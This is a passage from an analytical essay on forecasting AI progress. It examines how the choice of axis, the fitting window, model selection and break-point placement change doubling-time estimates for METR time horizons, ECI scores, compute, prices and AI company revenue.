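Data from inside AI companies offer a check on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models.

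Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google DeepMind, to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

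METR's tasks suit people without background knowledge, and Naam puts the resulting gap at up to tenfold. Even a tenfold gap would leave a factor of more than three of the 33 unexplained. The remainder could come from untidy work or from the conversion, which extends the five-point rule beyond the 4 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview at 80 percent. Naam's numbers are good evidence that a horizon on METR's chart is not the length of assignment a company can safely hand over, but weaker evidence of how much the two differ.

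His claim that the gap is widening depends heavily on the success rate. One can fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published ranges by treating each range as a single task length, its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

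The agents' 50 percent horizon grew about as fast as METR's long-run trend, or a little faster, while their 80 percent horizon barely moved. The calculation is rough, because each curve passes through only two points and the 80 percent horizons lie far below the shortest tasks used. But it shows how the same records can support opposite conclusions about the pace of progress. Success rates on long tasks rose a lot, which flattened the curve and left its upper end almost where it was.

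The tasks also changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learned to delegate work that suits the agents, success rates would rise without a better model, but if they began delegating harder work, the figures would understate the improvement. METR's fixed suite of tasks avoids this problem but is less like real work.

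### An exponential has no knee

The choice of axis matters as much as the choice of unit. An exponential curve drawn on a linear axis seems to bend sharply upwards, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the phrase "knee of the curve" for this bend. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. He thought information technology was beginning to reach it.

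The bend is a product of the drawing. Move an exponential earlier by s years and it becomes

y0·e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs)·y0·e^(rt),

which is the original curve multiplied by the constant e^(rs). Shifting the curve in time therefore does the same as stretching it vertically. People who draw charts usually stretch the vertical axis until the last value reaches the top, so two charts that cover equally many years of one exponential look identical, whichever year they end in. Half the height always belongs to the last doubling time.

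Lee's time horizons show the effect on real data. Each row of the table below represents a linear chart drawn when the model on the left was the newest, and each entry is a model's height as a percentage of the chart's full height.

| Newest model on the chart | GPT-3.5 (30 seconds) | GPT-4 (4 minutes) | o1 (40 minutes) | GPT-5 (3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 | 100 | | | |
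| o1 | 1.3 | 10 | 100 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 22 | 100 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 25 | 100 |

On a chart drawn in 2023, GPT-4 would have looked like the start of the curve's steep part, but it lies in the bottom one percent of the chart that ends with Claude Opus 4.6.

One could define the knee as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees. On a square chart that covers W years and ends in year E, with the final value at the top, the knee falls in year E − ln(rW)/r, where r is the continuous growth rate. For Malthus's 25-year doubling and a 200-year chart, that is 62 years before the end. The knee is in year 138 if the chart ends in year 200, but moves to year 188 if a chart of the same width ends 50 years later, even though the population has grown at the same percentage rate throughout.

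Kurzweil's phrase could still refer to something real, such as the date when machines become good enough at some task to change people's lives. But that date depends on a threshold, which a forecaster has to argue for separately because the shape of an exponential doesn't determine it. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, the one at which it reaches infinity.

### How people read growth curves

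People are poor at extrapolating exponential growth by intuition. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants the first values of exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to estimate later values intuitively. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. For the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, the value five steps later is about 22,000, so such an answer would be below 2,200. The errors were larger for series that grew faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

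Psychologists now call this exponential growth bias. Believers in a fast takeoff can fairly cite it to explain why their forecasts sound absurd to most people. But the participants were continuing a series whose rule the experimenters had fixed. Marcus's example of a baby that doubles its weight in four months illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to extrapolate correctly from a growth rate that won't last. At that pace, a baby of seven and a half pounds would weigh more than a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday.

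A logarithmic axis lets readers extend a straight line instead of imagining a curve, but it can make quantities harder to compare. Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, showed about 2,000 people in the United States a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. Asked whether more people had died in one week or in another, 84 percent of those with the linear graph answered correctly, against 41 percent of those with the logarithmic graph. On a logarithmic axis, the line rises as much in a week when the total goes from 1,000 to 2,000 as in a week when it goes from 20,000 to 40,000. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions and expressed different policy preferences.

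The study tested members of the public on death counts, so it does not measure how well forecasters read a chart of AI progress. People do make mistakes with those charts, too. One reader who commented on Marcus's essay blamed METR's logarithmic axis for the panic and claimed that a linear axis would show steady incremental gains. On a linear axis, the last step in Lee's series, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, would take up three quarters of the chart's height.

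## How the years chosen for the fit set the growth rate

On a logarithmic chart, the growth rate is the slope of the fitted line, which depends on the data points the forecaster chooses to include. METR's line is more than twice as steep if the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019, even though the longer fit includes every model in the shorter one.

### From measurements to a doubling time

The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the measurements gives an estimate of the doubling time. The table lists these logarithms for six leading models, using the horizons that METR published in January 2026. The logarithms are to base 2, so an increase of one unit is one doubling.

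| Model | Days after GPT-4's release | Horizon (minutes) | Logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The usual way to fit the line is ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. If x is the day, y the logarithm, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, the slope is

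b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

For these six models b is 0.0073 doublings a day, so one doubling takes 1/b, or 137 days.

If the fit leaves out the first GPT-4 and starts in November 2023, the doubling time drops to 112 days. The two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon, so including the earlier one adds eight flat months to the start of the series.

The slope formula multiplies the logarithm of each model's horizon by the model's distance from the average date, so models at either end of the window affect the slope most. If the first GPT-4's horizon were half as long, the line would be 11 percent steeper. Halving the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is nearer the middle, would make the line only 2 percent flatter.

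### Why short windows are noisy

The standard error of the slope, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is σ/√Σ(x − x̄)², where σ is the typical distance of a point from the line. Suppose the data contain m evenly spaced models a year over W years. The sum is then about mW³/12, and

standard error ≈ σ·√(12/m)·W^(−3/2).

A longer window reduces the error in the fitted growth rate because it contains more models, spread over more time. Halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8, and cutting it to a third multiplies it by 5.2.

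The table assumes a true doubling time of six months, four models a year, and a typical model half a doubling away from the line.

| Length of window | Standard error (doublings a year) | Range of doubling times in 95 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.87 | 3.2 to 40 months |
| 2 years | 0.31 | 4.6 to 8.6 months |
| 3 years | 0.17 | 5.2 to 7.2 months |
| 6 years | 0.06 | 5.7 to 6.4 months |

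Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the scatter were known, which four points cannot establish, and as if each model's deviation from the line were independent of the next one's. Deviations that persist from model to model make the true error larger. But AI companies now release models more often than they did in 2019, which partly makes up for the precision lost by using a short window.

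A trend line can fit a few years of data closely and still leave the growth rate uncertain. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, estimated doubling times for many AI trends. The size of the smallest model that scores above 60 percent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, halved every 3.3 months, based on five data points from two years. The computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months, based on 47 data points from 14 years. The straight line fits both series closely, accounting for 96 percent of the variation in the first and 98 percent in the second. But the 95 percent interval for model size runs from 2.5 to 5.1 months, which means that the smallest adequate model shrank by a factor of between 5 and 28 a year. The interval for computing power runs only from 5.1 to 5.5 months.

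Errors that grow or shrink with capability also distort the growth rate more when the fit covers a short period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's creators had estimated how long each problem would take a person, and they seem to have set the estimates for the easiest ones far too low. METR's contractors tried four problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes and needed between 8 and 84 minutes. The low estimates made weak models look even weaker. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on the benchmark and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had a longer horizon on the benchmark than on METR's tasks. An error of this size would have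 changed the growth rate much less over six years.

### Why old data can mislead

All this favours using every available year, provided that the growth rate stayed the same. If it changed, a longer window gives a more precise estimate of an average rate that may no longer apply.

With evenly spaced data, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the growth rates within the window. The weight at each moment is proportional to the time since the window opened multiplied by the time until it closes. The middle third therefore gets 48 percent of the weight, and the most recent third only 26 percent. If a quantity doubles every 7 months for four years and then every 3.5 months for two, a line fitted to all six years gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, which matches neither period. A line fitted to only the last two years would give the correct recent rate on average, but with about five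 times the standard error.

The choice of years therefore rests on an uncertain assumption about whether the growth rate stayed constant throughout the past. Statistical tests for a change in the rate can inform that assumption, but with so few models they cannot settle the question.

### METR's doubling times

The table collects METR's main estimates and converts each into growth per year, using the formula 2^(365.25/D) for a doubling time of D days.

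| Estimate | Models from | Doubling time (days) | 95 percent interval | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 | 207 | 166–240 | 3.4 |
| Original paper, without single-step tasks | 2023 | 172 | not given | 4.4 |
| Old task suite, late 2025 | 2019 | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6 |
| Old task suite, late 2025 | 2023 | 165 | 129–211 | 4.6 |
| Old task suite, late 2025 | 2024 | 109 | not given | 10 |
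| Enlarged suite, January 2026 | 2019 | 196 | not given | 3.6 |
| Enlarged suite, January 2026 | 2023 | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9 |
| Enlarged suite, January 2026 | 2024 | 89 | not given | 17 |

The January estimates imply that the horizon grows by factors of about 48, 330 and 5,300, respectively, over three years. The interval for the fit from 2023 excludes the other two estimates because METR's intervals account for variation in the sample of tasks but not in the starting year.

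The enlarged suite lowered GPT-4's horizons and raised the newest ones, which steepened the line fitted from 2023 but not the one fitted from 2019. The GPT-4 versions strongly affect the slope of the 2023 line because they are its first points, but hardly affect the slope of the 2019 line because they lie near its average date. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, partly because they would have needed different supporting software, so the 2019 line combines old estimates for these models with new ones for the rest.

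METR chose a long period for its fit because its first, shorter one gave unstable results. In exploratory work, it found a doubling time of about six months using nine models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months using only the 2024 models. METR concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, and it wrote 66 single-step tasks to measure models back to 2019. The early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that growth since 2023 matched the rate since 2019 to within 11 percent. The current version, which adds o3, reports that growth since 2023 was about 20 percent faster, though still within the margin of error.

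A long window also has the advantage of averaging over several advances in how companies build models. The jump after 2024 coincided with reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If reasoning models brought a one-time gain that companies have nearly used up, the growth rate since 2024 will not last, and the long-run average is the better guide to a future with both advances and pauses.

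The main argument against the long window is that its early points measure performance on a different kind of task. GPT-3 completed none of the software tasks that take people a minute or more, and GPT-3.5 completed 1 percent of them, so their horizons come almost entirely from single-step tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. The rate at which models improved on three-second questions may have little bearing on how quickly they improve on day-long projects. Training methods have also changed, and a forecaster who expects the new ones to stay in use has a reason to start the fit when they were introduced.

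The trend from 2024 alone, which METR considered too fragile, predicted growth more accurately than the long-run trend in the first test after the paper appeared. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, doubling every three and a half months. The paper's long-run rate would have given a factor of 2.5, and the three-month doubling time from 2024 alone would have given a factor of 8.

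A single nine-month test is still thin evidence, and the measurements behind it are less solid than they look on the chart. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The enlarged suite has more long tasks, but METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others. According to a later METR analysis, about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These long tasks have the most effect on the newest models' horizons, which a line starting in 2024 depends on most.

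Results from 2026 have not settled which growth rate is right. Taken at face value, Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours means that the longest horizon tripled in the four and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 86 days. But METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is wide enough to fit any doubling time between about 40 and 200 days, a range that includes all three of METR's January estimates.

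### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error that had made its trend lines slightly too steep. Its software had penalized steepness when fitting each model's logistic curve, so every curve came out flatter than the data warranted. For a strong model, which fails few of the available tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task, so the horizon came out too long. Weak models' horizons came out too short. The error therefore raised the recent end of the series and lowered the early end.

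METR reports that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less, but its account gives no new doubling times. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, and the models since 2023 span roughly seven and a half doublings. By this rough calculation, the doubling time would rise from 131 to about 137 days if only the newest model's horizon were cut by the full 20 percent. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 has a much larger effect, shortening the doubling time by 42 days.

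Other defensible choices would also lengthen every one of METR's doubling times. If METR caps the length of every task at eight hours, recent horizons fall by 10 to 15 percent and older ones by less. Allowing for errors in the task lengths could cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, while the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 barely change. Both adjustments lower the newest points most, which makes the fitted line less steep. The doubling time would increase by the largest proportion where the line covers the fewest doublings.

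### What the window does to a forecast

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* forecasts a one-month horizon in mid-2029, using a growth rate fitted to the longer span of years. If growth instead follows the trend of 2024 and 2025, the date moves to around 2027. METR has little confidence in the earlier date because only seven leading models came out in those two years.

The guide *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current level. Its dates assume a seven-month doubling time, but it also mentions a doubling time closer to three and a half months since 2024. At that faster pace, with task lengths measured in calendar time, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2027 instead of 2029, and year-long tasks in late 2028 instead of 2031. Because the slope depends on which years are fitted, the advice to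 watch it is incomplete unless it specifies the years.

### Which models the line includes

A fit also depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR usually includes only frontier models, meaning the best available at release, because it wants to measure how fast the limit of AI capability is rising. A fit to every release would describe the typical model instead. The two growth rates could differ considerably if companies began to release many small, cheap models, since these would lower the recent end of the line fitted to all releases.

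Keeping only record-holders introduces its own bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement happened to come out high. The more models METR tests in a year, the larger the upward error in the highest result is likely to be. METR also does not test every model. As of its May 2026 update, its chart had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

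O'Neill and colleagues used a narrower selection of models to project AI capabilities to 2030. They fitted their curve to the 10 of the 32 models in METR's data whose names contain "gpt". All 10 are OpenAI models, but they include gpt-oss-120b, which the company released for others to run themselves and which was not its most capable. The fit gave a doubling time of about seven months for the 80 percent horizon. The selection made almost no difference. Fitting all 32 models gives 6.8 months, with an interval from 6.0 to 7.8, and METR's own fit to frontier models gives 204 days, or 6.7 months. This agreement shows that the long-run rate doesn't depend much on the choice of company, but because all three fits begin in 2019, it cannot show whether that rate still holds.

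The same paper also shows selection among trends, which matters more than selection among models. It starts with 298 measures of AI progress and excludes any that were not growing, that fitted an exponential badly or whose doubling time was too uncertain. This leaves 158, of which it charts 12. This is a reasonable way to find clean estimates of doubling times, but it is not evidence that AI as a whole grows exponentially, because the filter removed the measures that did not.

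### Prices

The period chosen for the fit can change the direction of a price trend as well as its speed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips has historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote, in spring 2026. At that rate, the price would more than double in a year. If the usual decline had held for the eight months before the rise, the price would have risen by only 2 or 3 percent over the full year.

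A trend measured from a peak always shows a decline. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay for a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The price fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, which is a rate of about 65 percent a year. The price had been lower before March, so any earlier starting month would give a slower decline, or even a rise. Businesses also shifted some of their use away from the most advanced models, which may have lowered the average price without any model becoming cheaper.

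*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers a longer period, from January 2025 to July 2026, and shows that the measured rate also depends on the method. An index that follows the price of each model separately fell by only about 7 percent a year, since developers rarely made large cuts to the price of an existing model. An index that holds capability constant fell by nearly 40 percent a year, because new models offered more capability at similar prices. The paper can track the price of a completed task for only some of these months, so a comparison between the price per token and the price per task has to use the same months for both. Otherwise, an effect of the months chosen could be mistaken for a difference between the two prices.

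### Computing power

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) fitted a trend to only a few years of data. It found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The computing power used for training rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go.

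According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computing power used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI's growth rate implied more than ten doublings over that period, so a forecast based on it would have been too high by a factor of at least 700. This may be partly because the series ended with an unusually large run, which raised the end of the fitted line and took competitors years to match.

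Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* repeated the analysis with about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months. It concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure were biased towards rapid development by about a factor of two. A later Epoch AI study estimated that computing power at the frontier grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 (90 percent interval 3.6 to 4.9), doubling every 5.8 months. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power by about 2.4 million, compared with about 4,100 for doubling every six months.

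The long window gave the better forecast in this case, while the short one did in METR's first nine months. The two cases differ in what happened next, which nobody could have predicted from either chart. After 2018, spending on the largest runs fell behind the old trend, whereas in 2025 the methods behind the recent gains in time horizons were still producing improvements.

### Revenue

Annualising a few months of revenue produces the most extreme rates. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026.

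Anthropic's revenue tripled in those three months. Annualising assumes that it will triple three more times, which gives an annual factor of 3⁴, or 81. Raising the quarterly factor to the fourth power also magnifies any error in it. If the true quarterly factor were 2.7 or 3.3, 10% lower or higher, the annual factor would be 53 or 119.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows how long a company with $30 billion in annual revenue (a round figure for illustration) would take to reach that level at each growth rate.

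| Period behind the growth rate | Growth factor per year | Years until revenue equals world output |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies, 2024 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Leading AI companies, early 2026 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | 81 | 1.9 |

None of these rates can last a decade, including the one from 2024, so fitting the curve to a longer period only delays the point at which the forecast becomes absurd. Todd himself thinks Anthropic is unlikely to keep growing at its current pace, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

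The leading companies' combined growth rate could have risen without any of them speeding up. Todd puts OpenAI's long-run growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. Suppose OpenAI starts with nine tenths of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with one tenth and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. A fit to the latest year would show a clear acceleration, even though each company's growth rate was constant.

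## How the size of a claimed speed-up depends on where the break is placed

A forecaster who thinks the growth rate changed partway through the data need not discard the older years. They can fit one line up to some date, fit a second line from there on, and compare the slopes. The date is the break, and the speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one:

y = a1 + b1·t before the break,

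y = a2 + b2·t after it,

speed-up = b2/b1.

Here t is time and y is a measure on which steady progress gives a straight line, such as the ECI or the logarithm of a time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* compares growth of about 3 times a year before 2024 with 10 times a year since. On a logarithmic scale, this is a speed-up of 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3), rather than the 3.3 obtained by dividing 10 by 3.

The earlier slope, b1, is the baseline pace and the denominator of the speed-up ratio. When b1 is small, the ratio is very sensitive to errors in it, because even a small error is a large fraction of b1.

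### One set of scores, five breaks

ECI scores published by Epoch AI show how large this effect can be. Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models set a record, from GPT-4 at 126.2 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The table compares five break points, with a separate least-squares line fitted to the scores on each side of the break.

| First model on the later line | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
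|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.6 | 15.1 | 9.5 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5.1 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 8.4 | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.9 | 16.7 | 1.4 |

The slope after the break barely changes as the break moves, so nearly all the variation in the ratio comes from the slope before it. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and the next four record-holders together added less than four points, so the line before a mid-2024 break is almost flat. Placing the break later includes some of the fast progress in the earlier period, which steepens that line and shrinks the ratio.

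Adding older data has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extends the series back to March 2022, two and a half years before the break, with a result for GPT-3.5. If that model scored 113, the score Epoch AI gives a version from June 2023, including it raises the slope before o1-mini from 2.3 to 6.4 points a year and cuts the speed-up from 6.2 to 2.2.

The two lines in the table do not have to meet. At o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, the later line starts about 8 points above the end of the earlier one, and this jump does not count towards the speed-up. If the forecaster forces the lines to meet there, the slopes become 7.4 and 16.8 points a year, a speed-up of 2.3 times. The version with a jump fits these scores much better, since the squared distances from the lines add up to 19 instead of 91. It also fits the history, because reasoning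 was a new method that developers adopted within a few months.

The difference matters for a forecast because a jump happens only once, while a steeper slope continues. At the later slope, a further 30 points would take about 2.1 years if the fit includes a jump and 1.8 years if it does not.

### Breaks chosen after looking at the data

Forecasters usually notice a bend in a chart and then test for a change at that date. But models' scores scatter around even a perfectly steady trend, and somewhere in the series a few low scores will happen to come before a few high ones. When forecasters fix the date in advance, an ordinary significance test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Trying ten dates raises the probability of at least one false alarm to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, if the tests are independent. The true figure is lower because neighbouring breaks split the data in almost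 the same way, but it is still well above 5 percent.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to allow for the search for a break date. His supremum test calculates the usual test statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. Forecasters typically exclude dates in the first and last 15 percent of the data, because a break near either end leaves one of the lines with very few points. They then compare the result with the largest values that arise when nothing has changed. For a change in a single coefficient, the value needed for significance at the 5 percent level rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. At a date fixed in advance, chance would produce a statistic that high only about three times in a thousand.

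Climate scientists faced the same problem after an exceptionally warm 1998, when many commentators claimed that global warming had paused. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill examined the claim in *Global temperature evolution* (2017). The commentators had picked the start of the pause because the years after it looked flat, so the fair comparison was with the flattest stretch that ordinary year-to-year variation would produce somewhere in a steadily warming series. By that standard, the temperature records gave no significant evidence that the trend had changed since the 1970s.

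The change in the ECI is much clearer. The squared distances from a single line through the 18 scores sum to 167, compared with 19 for two lines that split at o1-mini. The F statistic, which compares this improvement with the remaining scatter, is about 53. The threshold for significance is 3.7 if the break date is fixed in advance and about 5.9 if it is found by searching. Andrews derived his values for long series without a trend, so they are only a rough guide here, but 53 is far above them. This is strong evidence that something changed in 2024, but the size of the change is less certain, since all five ratios in the table come from these same scores.

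### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data through December 2025, put the break in April 2024 and found that the best ECI score had risen about 90 percent faster since then. Epoch AI's later analysis groups the models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3.

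That baseline depends heavily on GPT-4. A line through the ten non-reasoning models that Epoch AI marks as record-setters rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, it rises by 10.8, and the reasoning models improve only 1.3 times as fast. The initial jump would then account for a larger share of their lead.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, relies less on any one choice of break. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One of the eight curves uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Another has a single break, found by a software search and kept only if the better fit outweighs a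 penalty for the extra parameters.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early part of the data, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and used it to predict the later scores. It then added the next observation and refitted the curves, repeating this to the end of the series. It judged each curve mainly by the average size of its errors over the following six months. A curve that bends to follow chance variation fits the past closely but predicts badly, so this method also reduces the risk of identifying a break that isn't real. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, partly because a faster schedule of releases can look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

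Three of the four measures showed a speed-up. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But on each measure alone, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

This uncertainty matters little over six months but a great deal over several years. Suppose one curve rises at a constant 14 points a year, while another starts at that rate but its rate increases by 3 points a year every year. After six months they differ by less than half a point, well within the measurement error. After five years they differ by 37 points, about as much as the whole gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

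On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where such training works best. However, the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any break would be hard to detect.

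### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks published in April 2026, includes the company's own estimates of a speed-up. The estimates use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The AECI draws mostly on benchmarks that Anthropic keeps private, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

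With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The slope before the break is almost the same in both cases, so this time the difference comes from the slope after it.

Mythos Preview was the only new record-holder after Opus 4.6, and it came out just 61 days later, so each point of error in its score changes the slope of the later line by six points a year and the ratio by nearly 0.4. With the earlier break, which leaves three models on the later line, the same error changes the slope by less than three points a year. Errors of that size are normal, as the 90 percent interval for Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index extends about 1.6 points in each direction.

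Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The company reported that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above a line fitted to its best models up to Opus 4.6, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. The line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was roughly on it. Opus 4.7 did not affect the ratio, because Anthropic calculates it from record-holders and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The baseline slope had also changed from 15.7 to 13.6, and dividing the slope of 67.4 by the new figure would have given a ratio of 5.0.

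Todd listed several possible reasons for the jump that spring. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI. The company might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large.

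### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Determining whether a jump also changed the slope requires data from later models. METR gained access to several of these before the public did, during an 11-week investigation. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The speed-up of 1.9, with its interval from 1.5 to 2.8, comes from the AECI alone. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's vaguer overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years' worth of progress would take about 12.6 months. Across METR's wider range, it would take anywhere from 8 months to more than 18, even if the new pace holds steady.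 Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* reports that the estimate also varied more across the methods METR tried than the 95 percent interval suggests.

Including unreleased models raised METR's figure for the speed-up. The Indian Express reports that the data included three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher number to the newer models. TheZvi argues that these models also change the shape of the curve. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it, but the internal models are too high to fit that pattern.

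Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The scores of seven successive Anthropic record-holders, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, rise by 13.2 points a year. Those of the next five, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rise by 18.5 points a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. The standard error of the later slope is about 4.5 points a year, so the scores are compatible with either no speed-up or a doubling. Without Fable 5, the later slope would be 14.3, hardly above the earlier one.

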